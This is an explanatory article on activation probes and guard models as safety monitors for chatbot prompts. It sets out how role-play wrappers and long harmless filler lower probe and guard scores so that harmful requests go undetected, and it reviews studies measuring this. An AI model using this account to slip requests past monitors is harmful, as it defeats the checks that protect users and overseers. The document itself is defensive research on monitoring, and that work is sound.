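# Activation probes and harmful content hidden in long prompts

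## How an activation probe turns a prompt into one score

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal states. Developers use probes to monitor what people ask a chatbot. The probe gives each prompt a score, and the developer can block prompts that score above a threshold or send them to a slower, more careful check. The probe does not change the language model. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a research tool for studying what an image-recognition network represents at each stage of processing. The use of probes as safety monitors is more recent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes for detecting cyberattack requests in the public versions of its Gemini models.

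The usual alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model that labels text safe or unsafe. Probes take far less compute to run, and they do about as well as moderately sized guard models on ordinary test prompts. It is less clear how well they do when someone has tried to hide the request. An attacker can disguise a request with a wrapper, text such as a role-play or a film script that reframes the request as something else, even in a prompt of only a hundred words. An attacker can also bury the request in filler, harmless text that makes the prompt longer but leaves the request's wording unchanged, for example by placing a harmful question between two software repositories. Attackers can combine the two, but wrappers and filler create difficulties for different parts of the probe.

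### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers.

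Tokens influence later tokens through attention. For each token, the layer computes how relevant every earlier token is. The softmax function then turns these relevance values into shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each value and dividing each result by their total. The token takes in content from the earlier tokens in those proportions. Information flows only forwards, so the last token's activation can carry traces of the whole prompt, while the tenth token's activation depends only on the first ten tokens. Text placed before a harmful passage can therefore change the passage's activations, but text placed after it cannot.

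### Training

Training starts from prompts that people, or another language model, have labelled harmful or harmless. The developer runs each prompt through the language model once (a forward pass) and saves the activations from one layer, often one near the middle. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing the activations on disk so that a team can try many probe designs without running the language model again. Training sets can be small. Theirs had 3,175 prompts, of which 1,928 were short attacks.

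In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as those involving medical advice. This is a broader target than harmful requests. They used about 8,000 synthetic examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

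The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in the activation. If a is the activation, θ the list of weights and b a constant, the score is

s = θ·a + b

where θ·a means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A second function, the sigmoid, converts the score into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of zero gives p = 0.5. Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the total cross-entropy loss. The loss is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds much more to the total than one with p near 0.5.

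Some developers replace the single list of weights with a small neural network. Kramár and colleagues pass each activation through two layers of width 100 before scoring it. Another method involves no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other and uses the difference as θ. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares this method with logistic regression.

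The last step is to set a threshold. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, a study of probes on disguised requests, flags everything with p above 0.5. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold on a separate set of validation prompts. They weight a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic.

### Why it costs so little

A guard model must process the whole prompt itself. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a guard with 8 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Their most complex probe needs 16,384, roughly a millionth as many. The ratio grows on long prompts because the guard's attention compares each token with all earlier ones, and that part of its work rises with the square of the length.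 At 100,000 tokens, their formula implies that the guard needs about 2.6 million times as many operations as the probe.

The comparison assumes that getting the activations takes no extra computation. That is reasonable for a company monitoring its own chatbot, because the chatbot has to compute them anyway to answer. It would not hold for an outsider who had to run the large model only to get activations for the probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guard model also adds delay if the answer has to wait for its result.

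Storing activations for training takes a lot of space when prompts are long. One token's activation of 8,192 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes at the usual two bytes per number, so a single prompt of 900,000 tokens would fill about 15 gigabytes for one layer. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts for reasons like this, and a probe trained that way is first applied to long prompts when it is in use.

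### Pooling

The labels apply to whole prompts and don't mark which tokens are harmful. The monitor also needs one decision per prompt, but the language model produces one activation per token. A pooling rule turns these activations into one score for the prompt. In the table, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n tokens in a prompt, and a₁ to aₙ are their activations. The formulas follow McKenzie and colleagues, with simplified notation.

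| Pooling rule | Score of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₜ₋₁) / t over all runs of t neighbouring tokens |
| Attention pooling | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where wⱼ = exp(q·aⱼ) / [exp(q·a₁) + … + exp(q·aₙ)] |

A last-token probe uses only the final token's score, so it relies on the model's attention to have gathered the relevant information at the end of the prompt. Mean pooling weights all tokens equally, including uninformative ones. Bajwa and Poesio had this problem even with short texts. Formatting tokens, identical in both classes, made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and weakened the pooled signal until they were excluded. Taking the maximum uses only the highest token score. The maximum of rolling means is a compromise.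 It slides a fixed-length window along the prompt (40 tokens in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments), averages the scores in each window, and keeps the highest average, so a suspicious sentence can trigger the probe but one odd token cannot.

In attention pooling, the probe learns a second list of numbers, the query q, together with θ. The query determines how much weight each token gets, and θ determines the token's score. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses the same mechanism on prompts to predict whether a model is about to make something up. Its probe first averages the activations with the weights wⱼ and then scores the average. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring each token first and then averaging the scores with the same weights. The order does matter when there is a neural network between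 the activations and the score.

The softmax probe is similar, but it computes the weights from the scores themselves instead of using a query. Each weight is proportional to exp(s/φ), where s is the score and φ is a fixed number called the temperature. The probe behaves like the mean at a high temperature and like the maximum at a low temperature.

### Two things called attention

Attention pooling borrows its name and its softmax from model attention, so the two are easy to confuse in discussions of long prompts. Model attention moves content from one token to another in every layer of the language model, and someone training a probe can't change it. Attention pooling happens afterwards, outside the model, and sets how much each finished activation contributes to the final score without moving anything between tokens. It also takes much less computation. Because the query never changes,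 the probe can keep one running total of the weights and another of the weighted scores, and update both as each token arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that the computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, not to its square.

If the last token of a long prompt drew almost nothing from a harmful passage near the beginning, a last-token probe would have little evidence of that passage, but attention pooling could still use the passage's own activations. Attention pooling can also fail. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which the word "jammer" received a high score, but the learned weights favoured "research" and "purposes" and gave "jammer" too little weight, so the prompt was scored as low-stakes.

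Both mechanisms share a limit that comes from softmax. If its inputs stay between m and M, no token among n can receive a share larger than e^(M−m)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this spreading out is unavoidable for models with a finite vocabulary. The proof doesn't show how much this harms a probe in practice, or at what length a particular probe breaks down. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that neutral filler hurt models' performance only slightly when they had to retrieve a fact from a long text, and that most of the loss came from passages competing with the right one. Harm detection is a different task from retrieval, so this result may not carry over.

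### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how burying harmful content in a long prompt affects each pooling rule. The prompt contains a harmful passage of 200 tokens, each scoring +4. Every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt when its pooled score is above zero.

Under mean pooling a prompt of n tokens scores

(200 × 4 − (n − 200)) / n = (1,000 − n) / n

which is negative once the prompt is longer than 1,000 tokens. The passage has then become less than a fifth of the text.

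For attention pooling, assume that the query gives each harmful token e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of a harmless one. The critical share is again a fifth, but of the total weight instead of the token count. The passage holds that share until there are 800 × 403 harmless tokens, so the probe flags the prompt up to a length of about 323,000 tokens. This limit is high because the assumed weight ratio is large. With a softmax probe at temperature 5, the setting McKenzie and colleagues used, a 5-point gap between scores gives a ratio of only e¹, and the limit is about 2,400 tokens. A limit of a million tokens would require a ratio of about e^7.1. The exponent must increase by 0.69 each time the prompt doubles in length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic rule for softmax in general.

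The maximum stays at +4 however long the prompt becomes, but using the maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer harmless prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger the probe, the chance that a harmless prompt of n tokens triggers it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Mean, harmful prompt | Attention pooling, harmful prompt | Maximum, harmful prompt | Chance that a harmless prompt triggers the maximum |
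|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1.00 | +3.98 | +4 | 0.05% |
| 2,000 | −0.50 | +3.89 | +4 | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | −0.95 | +3.01 | +4 | 2% |
| 900,000 | −1.00 | −0.59 | +4 | 59% |

A rolling mean over 40 tokens also gives the harmful prompt +4 at every length, since the window fits inside the passage. A harmless prompt would trigger it only if at least nine tokens in one window scored +4, which practically never happens under the same assumptions. However, the rolling mean misses harmful phrases of eight tokens or fewer. High scores on harmless tokens are also less independent in real prompts than assumed here. For example, a harmless paragraph about nerve agents may contain a dozen high-scoring tokens in a row.

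Real probes can wrongly flag short prompts too. Taking the maximum score over all tokens let Doda's probes catch every disguised attack in the test, but it also made them flag every harmless prompt in XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but are not. This is probably due in part to training the probes only on final tokens, so they never learned to give low scores to harmless tokens in mid-sentence. Kramár and colleagues designed their MultiMax and rolling attention probes to keep the maximum's resistance to dilution while producing fewer false positives.

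The example holds the harmful scores at +4, but a wrapper is meant to lower them. If a role-play lowers them to +1, the mean fails beyond 400 tokens and attention pooling fails beyond about 81,000, even if the weights stay the same. If the role-play lowers them below zero, every rule in the table fails at any length, because none of these formulas can produce a positive score from negative ones. The example also ignores that filler placed before the passage might lower the passage's scores through the model's attention. It doesn't cover last-token probes, whose single score depends entirely on what the model has carried forward to the end.

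Dilution also affects guard models. *LongGuard* (2026) found that they caught 76% of unsafe texts at 250 tokens but only 25% at 32,000 when the added text was harmless. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the space instead, the share caught fell much less, from 85% to 68%.

### Measuring success

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags, and the miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share it misses. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other. The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts are tested. Hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic, wording or form, produce more false alarms than small talk does.

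AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not require choosing a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy because scores from different kinds of probe do not share a common scale.

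A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector. McKenzie and colleagues' best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across their test sets, yet at a false alarm rate of 1% the best of them found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried. Even a 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. If, for illustration, one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a million prompts would contain 100 harmful ones, and a probe with those rates would flag 43 of them along with about 10,000 harmless prompts. This is why McKenzie and colleagues propose using the probe as a first filter, with a more compute-intensive model rechecking uncertain cases.

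Long prompts widen the difference between measures based on ranking, such as AUROC, and measures based on a fixed threshold, such as recall. In the worked example, a harmful prompt of 100,000 tokens scores −0.99 under mean pooling and a harmless one of the same length scores −1. The harmful prompt always ranks higher, so AUROC is 1, but recall at the original threshold is zero. Real scores vary from prompt to prompt, and that variation would usually be much larger than a gap of 0.01.

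## Last-token probes tested on disguised requests

Doda tested last-token probes, which the worked example left out, on the same harmful requests with and without wrappers. The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests and between 64% and 87% of the disguised ones. A probe may miss a disguised request either because the last token's activation no longer contains the information that the request is harmful, or because it contains that information in a form the probe does not use. Training a better probe could fix the second problem, but fixing the first would require reading other tokens.

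The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*. SafeSwitch uses small neural networks to estimate the probability that a request is harmful and the probability that the model will comply with it, and multiplies the two. If the product is above 0.5, SafeSwitch turns on extra output weights that steer the model towards refusing. If the probe misses a request, the model answers as usual. Han and colleagues had already noticed that their probes tended to miss harmful requests hidden among safe ones. In their main experiments, they let the model generate three tokens before reading its activations, which made it easier to predict whether the model would comply. Doda tested only probes that read the prompt.

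### Recall with and without wrappers

Doda used the released SafeSwitch probe for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar probes for Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B. The training prompts had no wrappers. The test requests came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests on several dozen topics. Doda made 900 disguised prompts by inserting SORRY-Bench requests into templates from HarmBench, another safety benchmark. The templates included role-play and various kinds of obfuscation.

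| Model | Recall, plain requests | Recall, disguised requests | False alarms on XSTest | Recall, disguised requests, widest probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 78.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 87.6% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 55.7% |

The plain and disguised prompts contained the same requests, so differences in topic can't explain the drop. The probes also worked well on unfamiliar sources, catching over 99% of the plain requests in AdvBench, another standard collection, and at least 96% of those in HarmBench.

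A lower threshold would catch more disguised requests, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless questions in XSTest. On Llama, the missed requests that Doda examined token by token had an average final score of 0.174, compared with 0.229 for XSTest. These averages suggest that no threshold would separate the two groups well, though individual scores may vary widely. XSTest is designed to be hard, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

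### Why a wider probe did not reliably help

The first layer of each probe compresses an activation to 64 numbers, so it might throw away information that would reveal a disguised request. Doda checked this by training probes with widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The last column of the table gives the results for the widest. Recall rose gradually by about six points on Llama and fell by eight on OLMo3. On Mistral it rose from 83.1% at width 128 to 91.9% at width 512, then fell to 87.6% at width 1,024.

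Each width has only one result, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. Doda also gives no false alarm rates for the wider probes, which makes it hard to tell whether the gain on Llama is a real improvement.

The training data probably explain this. A wider probe can use more features of an activation, but training rewards only features that separate plain harmful prompts from plain harmless ones. If 64 numbers are enough for that, nothing in training would make the additional weights pick up features that matter only when a prompt has a wrapper.

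### The directions that the probe can read

A probe whose first layer has 64 rows of weights responds to at most 64 independent directions in the space of activations. A change at right angles to all of them does not affect the score. Doda measured how much of the difference between groups of prompts lies within these directions.

To compare missed requests with harmless prompts, take the average last-token activation of the missed disguised prompts and subtract the average for the harmless training prompts. Call the result d. The projection Π keeps the part of d that lies within the probe's directions and removes the rest. The readable share is then

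E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose that activations had only three numbers and that the probe could read only the first two. If d were (1, 1, 8), the readable share would be (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 64), or about 3%. The real shares were similar.

| Difference between two groups' average activations | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful vs. harmless training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
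| SORRY-Bench vs. XSTest | 6.7% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Caught vs. missed disguised prompts | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Missed disguised prompts vs. harmless training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

For comparison, a random set of 64 directions would contain about 1.6% of any given difference, because an activation in these models has 4,096 numbers. The probes capture six to eight times that share of the difference they were trained on, but at most about twice that share of the difference between missed and harmless prompts.

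The low share does not establish that the probes overlook information about harm. The missed prompts have wrappers and the harmless training prompts do not, so the difference between them also includes role-play, length and unusual instructions. A good probe should ignore these, which would also produce a low share. Doda did not test harmless requests in the same wrappers, which would be needed to separate harm from format.

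Doda also compared the disguised prompts that the probe caught with those it missed. Within the directions that the probe reads, the difference between these two groups points in much the same direction as the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, with a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Doda interprets this to mean that the probe catches a disguised request when the request's last-token activation still looks like that of a plain harmful request. This is plausible, but the result is partly built into the comparison because the probe's own scores determine which prompts count as caught.

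### High scores at the request, low scores at the end

Doda next ran the same probes on every token of the missed prompts. Searching for the harmful request's original sequence of tokens located it in 87 of the 250 misses on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo3. In all 279 of these prompts, the probe's score rose above 0.5 somewhere in the request but was below 0.5 at the last token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. The averages were 0.998 and 0.168 on Mistral, and 0.946 and 0.121 on OLMo3. Plain harmful requests still scored high at the last token, with averages between 0.889 and 0.996 in samples of 50 from SORRY-Bench and 50 from AdvBench.

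The search failed for the other 60% of the misses, perhaps because the wrapper had changed the wording of the request or the way it split into tokens. Those prompts may well be more thoroughly disguised, so they might not follow the same pattern.

A high score within the request does not by itself show that the probe detected the harm there. The highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt on Llama also averaged 0.998, which is why taking the maximum over tokens flagged all of XSTest. The position test shows that scores fall between the request and the end of the prompt. To show that the early peak reflects harm, Doda would have needed to compare it with the peak for a harmless request in the same place.

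### Harmfulness and refusal

The last token of a chat prompt usually comes from the model's chat template, which adds a few special tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the message and the start of the answer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's message with activations at the last token of the template. They studied Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

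The researchers averaged the model's activations over harmful requests it refused and, separately, over harmless requests it answered. They then compared the requests that the model handled wrongly with these two averages. At the end of the user's message, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the average for refused harmful requests. At the end of the template, these requests were closer to the average for answered harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the message therefore seem to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and those at the end of the template mainly whether the model is about to refuse.

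An intervention supported this reading. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Shifting the activations of a harmless request in the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Both shifts should have had the same effect if the two directions represented the same thing.

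Models refuse most plain harmful requests, so a probe trained on plain prompts can do well by detecting an upcoming refusal. This could explain much of what Doda found. A wrapper that stops the model from refusing would then also lower the probe's score, even if other activations still represented the request as harmful. Doda did not test this explanation directly.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector from activations at the end of the user's message, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They tested it on disguised requests that had gotten the model to comply. The detector caught all the requests disguised with a template on both Llama models, but only 53.5% on Qwen2. Of the requests rewritten as persuasive arguments, it caught 41.6% on Llama2, 65.0% on Llama3 and 75.0% on Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, caught at most 17.8% of the persuasive versions. Reading a few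 tokens earlier can evidently help, but the detector still misses many disguised requests. A wrapper can also continue after the request, so the end of the user's message may not be the end of the request.

### Whether the signal is absent or unread

To separate the effect of a harmful request from that of the role-play around it, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) compared harmful and harmless requests in the same role-plays in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, keeping its topic and grammatical form, and put both versions into four role-play wrappers. They then subtracted the average activation of the harmless versions from that of the harmful ones.

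Let r be this difference without a wrapper and δ the difference with one. Their measure of how much of the original difference remains is

ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

A ρ of 1 means that the wrapper leaves the difference at full strength in its original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains in that direction. In the late layers of three models, when the role-play had turned a refusal into some other response, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request but 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens just before the answer. When the model still refused, ρ over those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

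This is stronger evidence that the request's own tokens still carry information about harm than Doda's position test was, because the harmless versions had the same wrappers. However, nobody independently checked the harmless versions, and for the Llama and Qwen models, the wrapped prompts lacked a short system message that the plain prompts had. Google's Gemma-2-9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the answer.

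The Gemma results also suggest that some of the missing signal is still present just before the answer. The difference between harmful and harmless requests there was about a quarter as large as without a wrapper, but ρ was only 0.11, so some of the remaining difference pointed in another direction. A probe trained on role-plays might detect that part, which a probe trained on plain prompts would make little use of. Because these are differences between averages, they don't show how many individual prompts a probe trained on role-plays could catch.

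Chowdhury and colleagues edited the model's activations before it answered, adding back the difference that the wrapper had removed. At the best settings, the model then refused every harmful role-play whose wrapper had previously defeated its refusal. They calculated the correction from the same requests they tested it on, so the 100% refusal rate is optimistic. In later tests on separate requests, some edits that reduced harmful answers also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. Such an edit can restore refusal without restoring the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

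Some disguises seem to remove the harmfulness signal from the end of the user's message as well. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Persona framing suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewriting the request in different terms suppressed the harmfulness signal, while the refusal signal remained active. Hiding the request in code suppressed both. The harmfulness signal partly returned once the model began to write its answer. A probe that reads only the prompt could therefore miss some requests that are rewritten or hidden in code, whichever prompt tokens it reads, at least if it relies on the direction that separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

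Training a new last-token probe on disguised prompts is the most direct way to test whether the information is absent there. If the new probe can tell harmful role-plays from harmless ones, the information was available and the old probe didn't use it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes a similar test. Its classifier uses last-token activations from every layer and is trained on WildGuardMix, which includes both plain and adversarial prompts. On WildJailbreak, a separate collection of disguised prompts, the classifier reached F1 scores of 92 to 98 on four models. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and its maximum is 100.

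These scores make it unlikely that wrappers usually erase all evidence from the last token. But the test may be fairly easy, since a simple classifier that used only the embedding layer, before the model had processed the prompt, scored between 79 and 94. The main classifier uses every layer, so its results don't show that a probe on a single layer would do as well.

### Changes across layers

Another possibility is that Doda's probes read the wrong layer. A network's last layers prepare its next word, so they might keep less information about the prompt than the middle layers. Several experiments have measured how well probes perform at different depths, but most mix plain and disguised prompts or use other kinds of data.

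*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) found that probes worked best in the middle layers, with an average F1 of about 79%. On Alibaba's 36-layer Qwen3-4B, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found a peak of 80.9 at layer 22 and 79.0 at the last layer, using records of AI agents' actions instead of single requests. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), which used a dataset that included attacks, accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. Han and colleagues also got their best pre-generation results from the deeper layers. Any decline after the peak was small compared with the drop in recall that Doda found for disguised requests.

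There is one report of a much larger decline for disguised prompts, a student's forum post on tests of Llama-3.1-70B (Hoffend, 2025). For plain harmful prompts, a measure of harm recognition peaked at layers 74 to 77 of 80 and fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For 60 disguised prompts, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%.

This is weak evidence that late layers suppress information about harm. The measure is the distance between the activations of a prompt and a supposedly harmless version of it, minus the distance between the activations of the harmless version and its paraphrase. In the disguised example Hoffend prints, the supposedly harmless version already contains the harmful request and the disguised prompt only adds a false system instruction, so the measure captures the effect of that instruction. Hoffend also acknowledges that there were no harmless prompts in the same format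 and that the pattern may have nothing to do with safety.

Mohammad and Bayazıt observed the opposite pattern in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated a separate harm direction for each layer and measured how strongly the last token's activation pointed along it. For harmful prompts, including disguised ones, this value rose through the middle layers and stayed high through the final layer. They derived the directions from training data that included adversarial prompts, while Hoffend measured distances without training a classifier. The two studies also used models of very different sizes, so their results could both be correct.

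For role-play, the results of Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the difference between harmful and harmless requests depends more on token position than on layer depth. In the same late layers, the difference was strong at the request and weak just before the answer. If late layers simply erased information about harm, it should have disappeared from the request's tokens too. Depth still affects what a probe at the end of the prompt is likely to detect. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged in the late layers. A probe on the middle layers may therefore respond to both, while one on the late layers could respond to refusal alone.

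### A model of the whole sequence

If the evidence is spread over earlier tokens, a detector could track how activations change across the prompt. Doda built a simple detector of this kind, again training it only on plain prompts. It processes the activations of all the tokens in the user's message in three steps.

First, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 64 directions along which token activations in the training prompts vary most. This reduces each token's activations from several thousand numbers to 64. Second, Doda fits two hidden Markov models to the reduced activations, one for the harmful training prompts and one for the harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats each token in a sequence as belonging to one of a few unobserved states, here two. Each state has its own typical range of activations, and the sequence moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each fitted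 model can calculate how probable a given sequence would be if it came from the same source as the model's training data.

The third step compares the two probabilities. For a prompt of T tokens, the score is

s = (1/T) × [log p(harmful) − log p(harmless)]

where p(harmful) and p(harmless) are the probabilities of the sequence under the two models. To take invented numbers, if the logarithms for a 120-token prompt were −9,000 and −9,060, the score would be 60/120, or +0.5. Doda chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the training prompts.

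| Model | Disguised requests caught | Last-token misses recovered | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 (94.4%) | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 (89.8%) | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 (94.5%) | 6.0% |

On all three models, this detector caught more disguised requests than the last-token probe and wrongly flagged less than half as many XSTest questions. The 64 PCA directions also contain more of the difference between missed and harmless prompts than the probe's own 64 directions. The share is 11.5% versus 3.5% on Llama, 29.2% versus 2.4% on Mistral and 33.7% versus 3.2% on OLMo3.

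These results don't show that the detector recognises harm inside a role-play. In the test, every prompt with a wrapper was harmful, and every XSTest question was harmless and had no wrapper. A detector that scored elaborate role-plays as more similar to the harmful training prompts than to the harmless ones would get the same results, but it would also flag a harmless request in the same role-play. The increase in the PCA shares is similarly ambiguous, since PCA keeps whatever varies most, including differences in format.

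Length could also contribute. Doda calculated the rank correlation between prompt length and score within each group, where 1 means that longer prompts always scored higher and 0 means no relation. It ranged from −0.03 to 0.29 for the disguised prompts and from 0.30 to 0.48 for XSTest. Length alone therefore does not explain the scores, but longer harmless questions tended to score higher, and wrappers make prompts longer. Doda did not match the two groups for length.

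This is a single-author workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and all three models are small by current standards. Doda presents the detector as a way to diagnose the probes' failures, not as a finished defence, and lists length-controlled tests as future work. These tests matter because dividing by T makes the score an average over tokens, so the score should be vulnerable to dilution, as mean pooling is.

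## Loss of attention to harmful text as prompts grow

Filler may also cause a last-token probe to miss a harmful request, if the model's attention carries too little information about the request to the end of the prompt. Chen, Wu and Hu measured this kind of loss in *LongGuard*, a study of guard models rather than probes. A typical guard model chooses its label at the final position of its input, so, like a last-token probe, it depends on the information that attention carries there.

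### Separating dilution from length

Filler makes a text longer and also makes the harmful passage a smaller share of it. Chen and colleagues built two sets of texts to separate these effects. In the first, they placed harmful and harmless user prompts and chatbot answers from 17 safety benchmarks in text from English Wikipedia, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. They discarded any Wikipedia text that at least one of several guard models flagged. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of the shortest texts in this set and 0.3% of the longest. In the second set, they repeated each harmful passage to fill the same lengths, so it makes up the whole text at every length.

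Average recall fell by 51 points in the first set but only 18 in the second. The second set repeats the harmful passage, which removes dilution but not length, so length accounts for roughly 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33. The split is approximate because hundreds of copies of one passage might cause a guard to make errors that a long article would not, and they also give it hundreds of chances to detect the harm.

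| Recall in Wikipedia text | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
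| Average of 13 guards | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 32.6% | 25.1% |

The full results have 15 rows because two of the 13 guards appear at both a strict and a loose setting. The averages here use the strict setting. Recall rises again at the longest lengths for NemotronGuardV2 and, by smaller amounts, for NemotronGuardV3 and Llama Guard 4, although Chen and colleagues describe it as falling steadily in every row. The researchers counted any output that didn't follow the required format as an error, whatever the correct label was, so some of the misses were formatting failures. At 32,768 words, 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's didn't follow the format, compared with at most 0.3% for nine of the 13 guards.

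The average false alarm rate stayed near 14%. At the longest length, guards flagged on average 25% of the harmful texts and 14% of the harmless ones, a small difference. Some guards became less likely to flag any text, harmful or harmless. Llama Guard 3's false alarm rate, for example, fell from 8% to 2% while its recall fell from 66% to 15%. A lower threshold for long texts might recover some of the lost recall, but recall at a fixed threshold doesn't show how much.

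Recall also drops with filler other than Wikipedia text. In a smaller test with six guards, it fell by 41 points with chat conversations, 35 points with computer code and 33 points with Chinese text. Guards trained on long inputs might do better. Most developers train and test on short text, although *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard whose developers also tested it on long inputs with sparse harmful content.

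### Whether length does harm by itself

The 18-point drop with repeated passages bears on a wider disagreement about long inputs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed filler between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, while keeping the distance between the problem and the question the same.

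*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* repeated the masking test and found a similar loss, but questions whether length causes it, as Du and colleagues claim. On a task of retrieving a number from a long text, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens. When the same filler was left visible, accuracy barely fell. Masking creates a long gap in the model's position numbering that does not occur in its training, and this gap may cause the loss instead.

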